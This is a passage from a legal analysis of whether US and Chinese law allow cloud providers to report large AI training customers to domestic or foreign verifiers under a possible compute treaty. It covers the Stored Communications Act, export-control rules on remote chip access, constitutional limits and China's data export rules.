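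The words "to the public" are harder to apply. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that UOP did not serve the public by letting its consultants use its internal email system, so the Act did not stop it from passing their emails to a newspaper. A cloud provider that rents to any business able to pay differs from UOP, even if it negotiates each large contract. But a company that builds one data center for one AI developer and rents to nobody else may well fall outside the definition. A landlord that supplies only the building and the power, while the tenant brings its own chips, provides no processing service.

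The Act is harder to apply when a provider that sells to the public also builds a dedicated cluster for a single tenant. A court could look at the whole business and find that the Act applies, or it could decide that the dedicated tenant is not a customer of the public service. Under the second reading, the Act would protect small tenants better than the large ones that a treaty mostly concerns. A careful provider would assume that the Act applies, because section 2707 lets a customer sue over a knowing violation.

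### Contents and customer records

Section 2702 protects the contents of communications more strictly than other information because, according to the Justice Department manual, the Act's drafters saw a greater privacy interest in contents. A provider may not knowingly divulge contents to anyone, at home or abroad, unless an exception applies. Section 2702(a)(3) bars it from knowingly divulging other information about a customer to a "governmental entity".

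Nearly every entry in the specimen record is non-content information about a customer. Workload type probably is too if the provider infers it from outside, but a provider that reads the tenant's code to determine it risks disclosing contents. If the provider instead asks the tenant on a form, it is the intended recipient of the answer, and the Act allows disclosure of a communication with an intended recipient's consent.

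The ban on disclosing contents would affect the fuller declarations that Baker and colleagues describe, which include training code, data and model weights. The U.S. Code extends the ban to material created by processing what a customer has uploaded, which fairly describes model weights. A provider would need the customer's consent, or another exception, to send the weights to any verifier.

### Why a foreign verifier is not a "governmental entity"

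Section 2711(4) defines a governmental entity as "a department or agency of the United States or any State" or of a state's political subdivisions. "State" here means an American state or territory, because the chapter uses the definitions in section 2510. Congress added section 2711(4) in 2006.

The ban on giving customer records to a governmental entity therefore does not cover a ministry in London or an international organisation in Vienna. Section 2702(c)(6) supports this reading, since it lets a provider give records to "any person other than a governmental entity". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, writes in *Privacy* that providers generally may not give non-content records to the government but may give them to private parties, subject to constitutional limits on revealing a user's identity.

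So a provider in Virginia could send the specimen record to a foreign verifier without breaching the Act, but would need legal process or an exception to send the same record to the Commerce Department.

The best argument against this reading comes from section 2702(c)(7), an exception Congress added in 2018. It lets a provider give customer records to a foreign government that has a special agreement with the United States. If providers could already give such records to any foreign government, Congress had no need to add the exception, and courts try not to read a provision as pointless. However, the U.S. Code has a matching exception for the contents of communications, where providers do need one, and Congress may have copied it into the rules on records. An exception also cannot widen the ban it qualifies, and this ban covers only disclosure to governmental entities. For the same reason,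 it does not matter whether a foreign ministry is a "person" under section 2702(c)(6), because a provider needs an exception only if a ban applies.

The result is less certain when the records reach the US government indirectly. The United States might belong to the international organisation on Route B and receive a copy of every declaration. Or BIS might adopt one of the options Avellar and Grunewald suggest and tell providers to report to private auditors, who would report to BIS. In both cases the first recipient is not a governmental entity, but a tenant could argue that the provider knowingly divulged the record to the US government through an intermediary. A treaty that relies on the Act's silence about foreigners should therefore control what information reaches the US government.

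The Act also gives the foreign government or international organisation on Routes A and B no way to compel a report. It lets a provider report voluntarily, but section 2703 gives powers of compulsion only to American authorities.

### Agreements under the CLOUD Act

The special agreements come from the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of 2018. Congress had found that foreign governments were ordering American providers to produce data that US law might forbid them to disclose. Under an agreement, a foreign government's authorities can send orders directly to American providers, which may disclose even the contents of communications. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. An agreement lifts the US ban on disclosure, but any duty to comply comes from the law of the country that issues the order.

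These agreements suit criminal investigations but are a poor fit for routine declarations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* describes their purpose as helping foreign partners obtain evidence of serious crime. The statutory conditions, published on the federal government's govinfo site, require each order to concern serious crime and to identify a specific person, account or device. An order for all tenants above a compute threshold would meet neither requirement. A government also may not issue an order to obtain information for a third government, so one member of a treaty could not collect records for the others. Orders may not target US persons, including companies incorporated in the United States, which excludes many of the tenants a verifier would most want to know about.

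An agreement could still help once a declaration has raised a suspicion. If British law made undeclared training runs a serious crime, British police could order an American provider to produce the records, and even the files, of one named tenant outside the United States.

The CLOUD Act also confirmed that American authorities can demand data a provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. Moving billing records from Virginia to Dublin therefore leaves them within reach of a US subpoena and also brings them under the EU's Data Act. Section 2703(h) of the U.S. Code lets a provider ask a court to cancel a US order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the order is for contents and the other country has a CLOUD Act agreement. An order for chip counts would not qualify, because chip counts are not contents.

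### Bulk personal data and countries of concern

If the foreign verifier is China or Russia, a provider must also consider the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025. It prohibits or restricts certain commercial dealings that give "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans.

A declaration would rarely contain enough personal data for the program to apply. The program applies to combinations of identifiers, such as a name linked to an IP address, when they cover more than 100,000 Americans in twelve months. For personal financial data, the threshold is 10,000. A provider that declares 200 tenants with two contact persons each would disclose the details of 400 people. Adding the login addresses of 100 employees per tenant would bring the total to about 20,000, still well below the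 threshold for identifiers. The program has no minimum for some data linked to government staff and sensitive government sites, which is a reason to leave out the contact persons of government tenants.

The program is also aimed at commercial dealings such as data sales and supplier contracts, and a compulsory report to a treaty body is hardly a commercial dealing. The program exempts transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises. The most exposed provider would be one that voluntarily gave China a very large file, perhaps in exchange for access to the Chinese market.

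### The 2024 proposal to report foreign training runs

The conflict between the Act and domestic reporting became a practical issue in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule for companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. These companies would have had to find out which customers were foreign, and to collect, verify and keep identifying information about them. Separately, they would also have had to report any transaction they learned of, by or for a foreign person, that resulted or could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

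The provider would have had 15 days to file a report including the foreign person's identity and address, means of payment, telephone and email contacts, and information about the training run. Most of these fields also appear in the specimen record. But the proposal covered only foreign customers, and each report would have been due after a particular transaction, not on a regular schedule.

That April, the lawyers Richard Salgado and Robert Litt objected to the proposal. Salgado had directed Google's law enforcement and information security work, and Litt had been the US intelligence director's chief lawyer. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) noted that the proposal covered services that provide "processing" or "storage", while the Act covers "computer storage or processing services". The same companies therefore appeared to fall under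 both, and the rule would have required them to give the government what the Act forbids them to give it.

Neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute, so the Department had to rely on another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency. Salgado and Litt replied that a general law from the 1970s does not displace a later, more specific one. Congress could have added an exception for presidential emergencies to the Stored Communications Act but did not.

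They noted that the proposal and its explanatory material never mentioned the problem. The Department's best argument would have been that the 1977 law expressly lets the president require reports on the transactions it covers. But section 2703(c) allows a governmental entity to require customer records "only when" it uses one of the listed methods, and a general reporting power is not on the list. Arguing that the customers were foreigners would not have helped much either. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Act protected the emails of an Indian citizen whose account was on American servers. The case concerned contents, but nothing in the ban on disclosing records limits it to American customers.

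In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty. The Department had not yet issued a final rule, so it had given no formal answer. The proposed requirement to identify foreign customers also rested on a 2021 order, so it kept part of its legal basis, but as a proposal it binds nobody.

### How a provider could lawfully report at home

#### A new exception

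The cleanest solution is for Congress to amend the Act, as it did in 2018, for example, when it added the exception for foreign governments. It would need to add an exception to section 2702(c) permitting the provider to send declarations to the national authority, and an entry to section 2703(c) allowing the authority to demand them. The amendment should list the reportable fields, or tenants and providers will argue about whether the exception covers each one.

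A treaty might have the same effect as an amendment, since a treaty that the Senate has approved can override an earlier statute. But it does so only if American courts can apply it directly, and they probably could not if it left each member to write its own reporting law. An agreement that the president makes alone is even less able to override a statute. In 1998 Congress passed a statute to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an AI treaty would probably need one too. That statute would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech.

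#### A subpoena

Under section 2703(c)(2), a provider must disclose certain basic records in response to an administrative subpoena, which is an agency's written demand, or to a subpoena from a grand jury or a trial. A judge need not approve an administrative subpoena first, and the agency need not notify the customer. But a statute must authorise the agency to issue it, and the list of records leaves out the ones a verifier most needs:

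| Specimen entry | On the subpoena list? |
|---|---|
| Tenant's legal name | Yes |
| Ultimate parent | No |
| Contact person | Unclear, because the customer is the company |
| Email and IP addresses | IP addresses, yes; email addresses, probably |
| Means of payment | Yes |
| Site | No |
| Chip count | No |
| Dates | Yes, as start date, length of service and session times |
| Estimated FLOP | No |
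| Type of workload | No; the list covers the type of service the provider sold, which may say little about the tenant's use of it |

An agency could use subpoenas to learn who rented from a provider and for how long, but not how much computing power they used. It would need a warrant, the customer's consent or a court order under section 2703(d) to learn how many chips a customer used. To get the order, the agency must offer specific facts that show reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. It cannot meet that test for routine declarations, because providers file them before anyone suspects a crime.

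#### Consent

A provider may disclose customer records to the government with the customer's "lawful consent", and the government may require records on the same basis. Consent covers every field in the specimen record, including the FLOP estimate. It is also fairly easy to obtain, because a tenant that wants 16,000 chips signs a negotiated contract, and the provider can add a clause on declarations. The customer is the company, so under this Act the provider does not need consent from each employee.

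Consent alone would leave the scheme voluntary. A law could forbid providers to rent above the compute threshold to any customer who refuses consent. Customers might then argue that they had not truly consented, so Congress would do better to enact the exception directly. Until then, consent is most useful for a voluntary scheme or a trial before a treaty enters into force.

The Act has two other exceptions that a provider might rely on. One covers disclosures "necessarily incident" to providing the service or protecting the provider's own rights or property. A provider that would lose its chips for not reporting could invoke this exception, but the government's own demand would be the cause of that loss, and a court may be reluctant to let an agency create an exception that way. The other allows disclosure in an emergency that involves danger of death or serious injury. It could cover a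 report about one alarming training run, but not a report every six months.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Export control law has given providers new reasons to investigate their customers. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers and preventing unauthorised remote access.

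The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes much further. As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

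#### When an operator needs a licence

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so knows that they will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need a licence.

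The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance for a given type of calculation is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the specimen's chips reach 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second at 16 bits, each scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. At that score, 750 chips reach the threshold, and the specimen cluster's 16,000 chips total about 21 times the threshold.

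The threshold measures capacity, whereas a treaty threshold in FLOP measures the size of a job. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days and would need more than a year to reach 10^25. An operator could therefore need a licence for a tenant whose job is too small to declare under a treaty. A job large enough to declare could also require no licence, since the rule does not cover capacity rented by an American or French tenant.

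Operators cannot avoid the rule just by spreading a tenant across several sites because, according to Morrison Foerster, the total covers linked data centers, which share resources and balance workloads as one system. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in some places to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies", so an operator with two Chinese tenants of 400 chips each would be wise to count their chips together.

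#### What operators must find out

Data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and check whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. In practice, an operator needs to know where each tenant and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, who owns or controls the tenant, and how much capacity it receives. Because the rule also covers indirect access, the operator has to ask whether the tenant is reselling capacity.

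Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, do not need a licence. An operator relying on this exclusion has to establish what the tenant uses the chips for, but workload type is the least reliable entry in the specimen record.

These duties would make declarations easier to introduce, because providers subject to the rule will now have to ask who each tenant's ultimate parent is. A Chinese parent may hesitate to answer, since China has laws against cooperating with foreign measures.

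#### What they must report

The rule does not require operators to regularly declare all their tenants. Operators that need a licence must apply to BIS, which decides case by case. Data centers that were already providing a significant volume of computing power to the listed companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, if they want to continue. Operators with no such customers must still investigate their tenants, but they have no reason under the licence requirement to send BIS a list.

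The rule's summary includes a reporting requirement, but it concerns chip shipments. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because they might be diverted. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if certain reports are made, which Morrison Foerster describe as reports by the party that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. These are very different from twice-yearly reports on each customer's computation.

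#### The Act and licence applications

A licence application could still conflict with the Stored Communications Act. An American cloud company that applies for a site in Malaysia may have to tell BIS, a governmental entity, which tenant will use the chips and how many chips it will use. The Act is a much smaller concern for a foreign company with no American operations, because US courts presume that statutes do not govern conduct abroad.

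Salgado and Litt's objection is weaker here than it was in 2024. BIS's export rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is newer than the Stored Communications Act, so the tenant can no longer argue that the later law prevails, but can still argue that the specific law prevails over the general one. An American provider can avoid the dispute by obtaining the tenant's written consent before applying, and a tenant that wants the chips has good reason to give it. Providers can ask BIS to confirm that consent is enough by submitting comments until 19 January 2027.

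## United States: constitutional limits on compelled reporting

If Congress removed the statutory obstacle and ordered providers to send declarations to an American national authority, the Constitution would still limit what the order could require. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a compulsory demand for private records can count as a search even if no officer enters a building. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Both amendments restrain only the government, so a provider that chooses to report to a foreign verifier has no constitutional claim. It may have one if an American statute requires it to report, regardless of who receives the record.

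### The tenant's claim

Under the *third-party doctrine*, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not object when investigators obtained his cancelled checks and deposit slips from the bank, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber had dialled. An invoice for 16,000 chips looks much like these records, because the tenant has to tell the provider how many chips it wants and the provider needs that number to send a bill.

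*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained phone company records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to, and the Court held that acquiring seven days of such records was a search. The records revealed almost everywhere he had been. He also had not shared them in any ordinary sense, since modern life practically requires a phone and the phone creates the records automatically.

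In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court went further. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, and the Court held that police conducted a search by looking at only two hours of one man's movements, even though he had switched the service on himself. But the Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and it repeated its view in *Carpenter* that location data differ in kind from bank records and dialled numbers.

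Most of the specimen record is more like bank records than location history. A chip count does not show where anyone has been, and a company that negotiates for a cluster knows that the provider will measure its use. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), concludes that a tenant probably has no Fourth Amendment protection for records of the computing power it buys and uses, but keeps protection for encrypted content. Some courts still apply the third-party doctrine broadly to digital records. Fallon, a lawyer who writes on data privacy, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally cannot expect privacy in their unprotected Google searches.

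Of the entries in a declaration, login IP addresses are the most similar to the location data in *Chatrie*, because months of them could show roughly where an employee worked and travelled. Several appeals courts have held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect IP addresses, but a declaration would be safer if it listed the addresses without the login times.

Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie*, would drop the third-party doctrine and ask who owns the data. Google's contract described the location data as the user's own and let him edit or delete it. Under that test, a cloud customer would have a strong claim to its model weights but a weak one to the provider's invoices.

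A tenant could also consent in its rental contract. Lu reports that courts disagree about whether accepting terms of service gives up Fourth Amendment rights, and that some look at how clearly the terms mention cooperation with the authorities. A negotiated clause that lists the declared fields ought to satisfy most courts, but it would not settle the provider's claim.

### The provider's claim

The Fourth Amendment protects "papers", which include business records, so a provider can object on its own behalf even if its tenants cannot.

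The most helpful precedent for declarations is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury had required banks to report domestic cash transactions above $10,000 and identify the customers. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement six to three. It reasoned that a bank is a party to the transactions it reports, and that companies have no unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret. It also noted that the Treasury had asked for a limited and clearly described set of facts, related to a problem that Congress could reasonably address. But two of the six justices, whose votes the majority needed, warned that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

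The Court was stricter in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, where Sotomayor (2015) wrote for a majority of five. A city ordinance required hotels to record details of their guests and show the register to any police officer on demand. Police could arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck down the inspection power because it gave owners no chance of "precompliance review", meaning a hearing by a neutral decision-maker before any penalty. The city could meet this requirement by issuing an administrative subpoena, which a judge or hearing officer would review only if the hotel objected.

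A New York City ordinance came closer to a declaration. It required home-rental platforms to report every short-term rental each month, including the host's name and contact details, the address, the nights rented and the fees. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), federal trial judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He found that the platforms had their own privacy interest in these records, because secrecy kept them from competitors and helped retain customers. He praised the precise list of fields but thought the scale "breathtaking", since Airbnb alone had handled more than 700,000 bookings in the city in 2016. The city had no grounds to suspect most of these hosts and had managed until then with 15 targeted subpoenas.

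The ordinance also offered no review before each deadline. Under the city's first reading of the penalty clause, Airbnb could have owed more than $1 billion for ignoring the ordinance for a year. The city argued that the lawsuit itself counted as review, but Engelmayer replied that a platform must be able to challenge each demand as it applies to that platform. His ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Airbnb and the city settled in 2020, and the city adopted a narrower law that required quarterly reports.

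A cloud declaration resembles the New York reports in form, because it is regular, covers customers under no suspicion and goes to a regulator by a deadline. With a high threshold, though, it has more in common with the bank reports. A provider with 200 tenants above the threshold would report only those tenants, in about 400 entries a year, each triggered by an unusually large transaction. The comparison with banks weakens as the threshold falls. At 10^22 FLOP, or about $14,000 of rented computing, a large cloud company might have to report much of its AI business.

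A government might avoid the problem by arguing that AI clouds are a "closely regulated" industry, in which businesses can expect less privacy. Courts have put only mining, firearms, liquor and junkyards in that category. In *Patel*, the Court refused to add hotels because, as the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reported, they pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Large training runs might pose such a risk, but cloud computing has no long history of close regulation, and Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads *Patel* as narrowing the category. The argument is therefore an unreliable basis for a reporting requirement.

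### Facts, judgements and encrypted data

Lu distinguishes between reporting objective figures, judging what a model is for, and giving the government access to encrypted data. The distinction matters under the First Amendment as well as the Fourth.

Courts are fairly tolerant when the government compels a business to disclose facts. Under the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to disclose names, payment details, IP addresses and the size and time of a training run would pass, with national security as the government's interest. A duty to decide whether a model could help with malicious activity, like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, probably would not, because the provider would have to give an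 opinion about software it may be unable to inspect.

Applied to the specimen record, the distinction gives these results:

| Entry | Fact or judgement? | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's legal name | Fact | None needed |
| Ultimate parent | Fact if documents show it; partly judgement if control is disputed | Report the tenant's signed statement |
| Contact person | Fact | Use a general mailbox |
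| Email and IP addresses | Fact | Leave out login times |
| Means of payment | Fact | Give the type of payment, not the account number |
| Site | Fact | Keep it from the public |
| Chip count | Fact | Keep it from competitors |
| Dates | Fact | Report start and end dates only |
| Estimated FLOP | Fact if the law fixes the formula; otherwise partly judgement | Fix the peak speed and default utilisation in the law |
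| Type of workload | Depends on how the provider finds out | Report the tenant's statement, or "unknown" |

A provider that fills in *type of workload* by copying "training an AI model" from the tenant's form is reporting the fact that the tenant said so. If software infers the answer instead, a law that makes the provider certify the estimate as true compels something closer to an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A court might still accept a requirement to report "training", which is a far less contentious label than "disinformation", but a requirement to report "dangerous training" would be much harder to defend.

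A duty to investigate also raises a Fourth Amendment problem. The Amendment covers a private company's search if the company acts as the government's agent. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned files for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report the images it found but not to look for them. By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the Commerce proposal would not have made providers agents, since it covered only training runs they knew about. A law that ordered providers to monitor every tenant's workload would be riskier.

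The provider could reply that measuring electricity from outside reveals no content. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), where police had measured the heat coming from a house. But that decision rested heavily on the special protection of the home, so a tenant in a data center has a weaker case.

Two federal appeals courts have held that investigators went beyond a company's own search when they opened files that its software had flagged but no employee had viewed, though two others have disagreed. An authority that receives the automated label "training" and wants to see the training data should therefore get a warrant.

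Some providers could not open the files even if a law required it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing so that the provider cannot read it. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software that defeats this protection would be compelled speech, because courts have treated some computer code as expression and because the software would contradict the provider's public promises about privacy. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and a law requiring a way into every customer's data would not be narrowly tailored.

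The speech argument is less certain than the rest of Lu's analysis because courts distinguish expressive code from code that performs a function. In the best-known dispute, the FBI demanded in 2016 that Apple write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts had fully resolved the question. A declaration that contains no content avoids this dispute.

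### Could the usage figures fail too?

Lu treats the Fourth Amendment mainly as a protection for users, which may make the objective fields look safer than they are. New York's ordinance covered nights and fees, which are as objective as a chip count, and Engelmayer still thought the platforms would probably win. A provider could argue that its privacy interest is stronger than Airbnb's, because a list of its largest tenants, with dates and volumes, would be very valuable to a rival.

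A high threshold only partly answers this argument. It leaves most customers of a general cloud company out of the declaration, but a specialised AI cloud may have only ten tenants, all of them above the threshold. Its declaration would disclose its whole customer list, which is what troubled Engelmayer.

A court would still have good reasons to follow *California Bankers*, a Supreme Court decision about an act of Congress that allowed reports on customers under no suspicion. New York could find illegal rentals through neighbours' complaints and then send a subpoena, whereas few outsiders would notice a secret training run. Congress should record evidence of this difference when it passes the law, because Engelmayer gave considerable weight to the city's failure to show that targeted subpoenas did not work. Even so, the provider's objection is serious enough that a law without any review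 before compliance would be at real risk of being struck down.

### What a treaty cannot authorise

Even a treaty that overrides an earlier statute cannot override the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a military court had tried an American civilian without a jury for killing her husband, a sergeant, at an air base in England. The government relied partly on an agreement with Britain that gave American military courts jurisdiction. The Supreme Court ruled for her, and Justice Black's opinion for four justices said that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from constitutional limits. The Court applied this principle to free speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when it struck down a ban on signs criticizing foreign governments near their embassies, although the United States has a treaty duty to protect embassies' dignity.

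American negotiators can't promise a verifier more than Congress could order on its own. The 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention stays within this limit by requiring officials to obtain a warrant if a plant's owner refuses an inspection. An AI treaty similarly needs a clause that lets each member carry out its duties in line with its own constitutional rules on searches.

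The law on declarations should list the fields, exclude content, and let a provider object before each deadline, with no penalty until a judge or hearing officer has ruled. Few providers would need to object, and hearings would seldom delay anything urgent, because a twice-yearly report usually arrives after the job has finished. A short time limit for rulings would stop providers from using objections to stall.

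Limits on how declarations are later used would also help. In *Patel*, the Court said that warrantless inspections are easier to justify when their main purpose is something other than ordinary crime control. A law that sent every declaration straight to prosecutors would weaken that justification. Engelmayer was also concerned that New York could share the platforms' data with other agencies and might have to release some of it under public records law. Congress could exempt declarations from public records requests and require a warrant before investigators use a declaration to obtain the tenant's data.

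Lu accepts that such restraint has a drawback, because the figures easiest to collect lawfully may be of little use in judging how dangerous a model is. A verifier would learn that a tenant had used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, but it would need the tenant's cooperation, a warrant or privacy-preserving hardware to find out what the tenant had built.

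## China: data export, state secrets and laws against foreign demands

An American provider can report its tenants to a foreign government more easily than to its own, while the reverse is true of a Chinese provider. Article 35 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires Chinese providers to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for an investigation. Article 36 forbids them to give data to foreign law enforcement bodies without permission. The trade policy analyst Cory (2026) argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that this asymmetry is deliberate.

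The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in DigiChina's translation published at Stanford University, defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form". Article 36 therefore covers the chip count as well as the contact person's email address.

### Approval for foreign authorities

Under Article 36, Chinese authorities handle foreign bodies' requests for data according to Chinese law and treaties, or on the basis of reciprocity. The article also bars anyone in China from giving data stored in the mainland to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. This ban applies even if nobody has requested the data, so a provider that volunteers a declaration to such a body also needs approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information. A breach of Article 36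 can cost a company up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), or up to 5 million yuan and its business licence if the consequences are serious.

On Route A the rule clearly applies, because BIS investigates and punishes export violations and so is a law enforcement body by any ordinary definition. An international organisation on Route B is a harder case, partly because the English translations differ. DigiChina's translation refers to institutions "of foreign countries", while the official one, the National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), refers to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body". Only the Chinese text has legal force, and it uses the ordinary word for a foreign country, which is closer to DigiChina's wording. An organisation that checks FLOP totals and cannot punish anyone also doesn't look much like a law enforcement body.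 But if its members' export-control agencies can read the declarations, Chinese officials could say that the provider had indirectly supplied data to those agencies, so a provider on Route B should ask for approval anyway.

A treaty helps less under Chinese law than under EU law. Under Article 36, treaties are one basis on which Chinese authorities handle requests, but companies still need approval. Unless a Chinese rule gives standing approval for a list of fields, a provider might have to apply again for each twice-yearly report.

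Storing the records in Singapore or Hong Kong would take them outside Article 36, which covers only data stored in the mainland. But a provider that moves them there from the mainland is exporting data, which China regulates separately.

### Personal information

Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's data regulator, issued in March 2024 set the export requirements according to how many people's information a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

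| People | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | No procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | No procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

A provider with 30 tenants above the treaty threshold and two contact persons for each would export the details of 60 people. This would require no procedure, and neither would exporting the details of about 20,000 people, as in the larger example used for the US bulk-data rules. The provider must still tell these people who will receive their information and why, and Article 41 applies if the recipient is a law enforcement body.

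The provider has to rely on these low numbers because the other exemptions fit badly. One covers exports necessary for a contract, but Arnold & Porter (2025) report that the CAC's guidance requires the individual to be a party to the contract. In a cloud rental, the company is the party, not its contact person.

Sensitive information has no such minimum. It includes financial account details and records of a person's movements, so exporting even one sole trader's bank account number would require a standard contract or certification. A foreign ministry is as unlikely to sign China's standard contract as the EU's. A declaration would avoid the problem by giving only the type of payment and leaving out login times, which also helps under the US Constitution.

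The low thresholds do not apply to operators of *critical information infrastructure*, meaning networks whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the economy. A large cloud company could well be such an operator. Article 39 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires these operators to store personal information and important data in China and to pass a security assessment before sending either abroad (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center). They might need an assessment to send even one contact person's details abroad.

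The regulator enforces these rules. In July 2026 its Shanghai office announced a fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, on the Shanghai branch of the travel company Ctrip. According to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026), this was the largest fine yet for breaking the cross-border data rules. The office said only that Ctrip had not met the security assessment requirements and had exported personal information illegally. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Cory cites a September 2025 case in which the regulator penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval. A foreign cloud company's Chinese subsidiary therefore has to follow these rules even when it sends personal information to its own head office.

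Ctrip and Dior serve consumers, whereas a declaration involves far fewer people. On 24 July 2026 the CAC also answered three common compliance questions, which MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026) describes as part of a shift from building the framework to making it predictable. A provider can largely predict the result for personal information by counting people, but it has no such method for the company entries.

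### Could large-job records be "important data"?

*Important data* is a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked or misused. Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law, ministries and regions draw up catalogues of it, and according to Cory, they must follow the framework in a March 2024 national standard. A stricter category, core data, covers matters such as national security and the "lifelines" of the economy.

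No published catalogue appears to list AI computing capacity or cloud usage records, but Beijing's export lists for the car industry contain close parallels. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), a list for companies in the city's free-trade zone, treats data as important if they reveal how an area's electric-vehicle charging network operates. Its examples include the location of charging stations, how heavily drivers use them, and billing information. If the entry covered data centers instead of charging stations, it would describe most of the specimen record. A 2026 list from the same government adds lists of important customers in the connected-car sector and supply-chain data above a certain scale.

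A single record about one private tenant is unlikely to fall into this category. A full declaration is much more likely to, because of what its records reveal together, and an official who wanted to classify it could easily justify doing so.

Under the 2024 rules, a provider does not need to apply for an assessment of important data unless an authority has notified it that the data is important or publicly listed the data as such. A provider that continues to export the data then has two months to apply, according to China Briefing's *China’s Cross-Border Data Transfer*, which summarises official answers. For example, a provider that files its first declaration in July and receives a notice in September must apply by November, and its January declaration depends on the outcome.

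For a security assessment, the provider first assesses the risks itself, then applies to the national regulator through the regulator's provincial office. The regulator considers the purpose and necessity of the export, the law of the recipient's country, the recipient's ability to protect the data, and the contract between the provider and the recipient. It has 45 working days after accepting the application, and can extend that for complicated cases. An approval lasts three years, so one approval could cover six twice-yearly declarations if nothing important changed. But the procedure was designed for commercial recipients. When the recipient is the US government, the regulator has to judge whether a rival state will protect Chinese data, which does not seem like a technical question.

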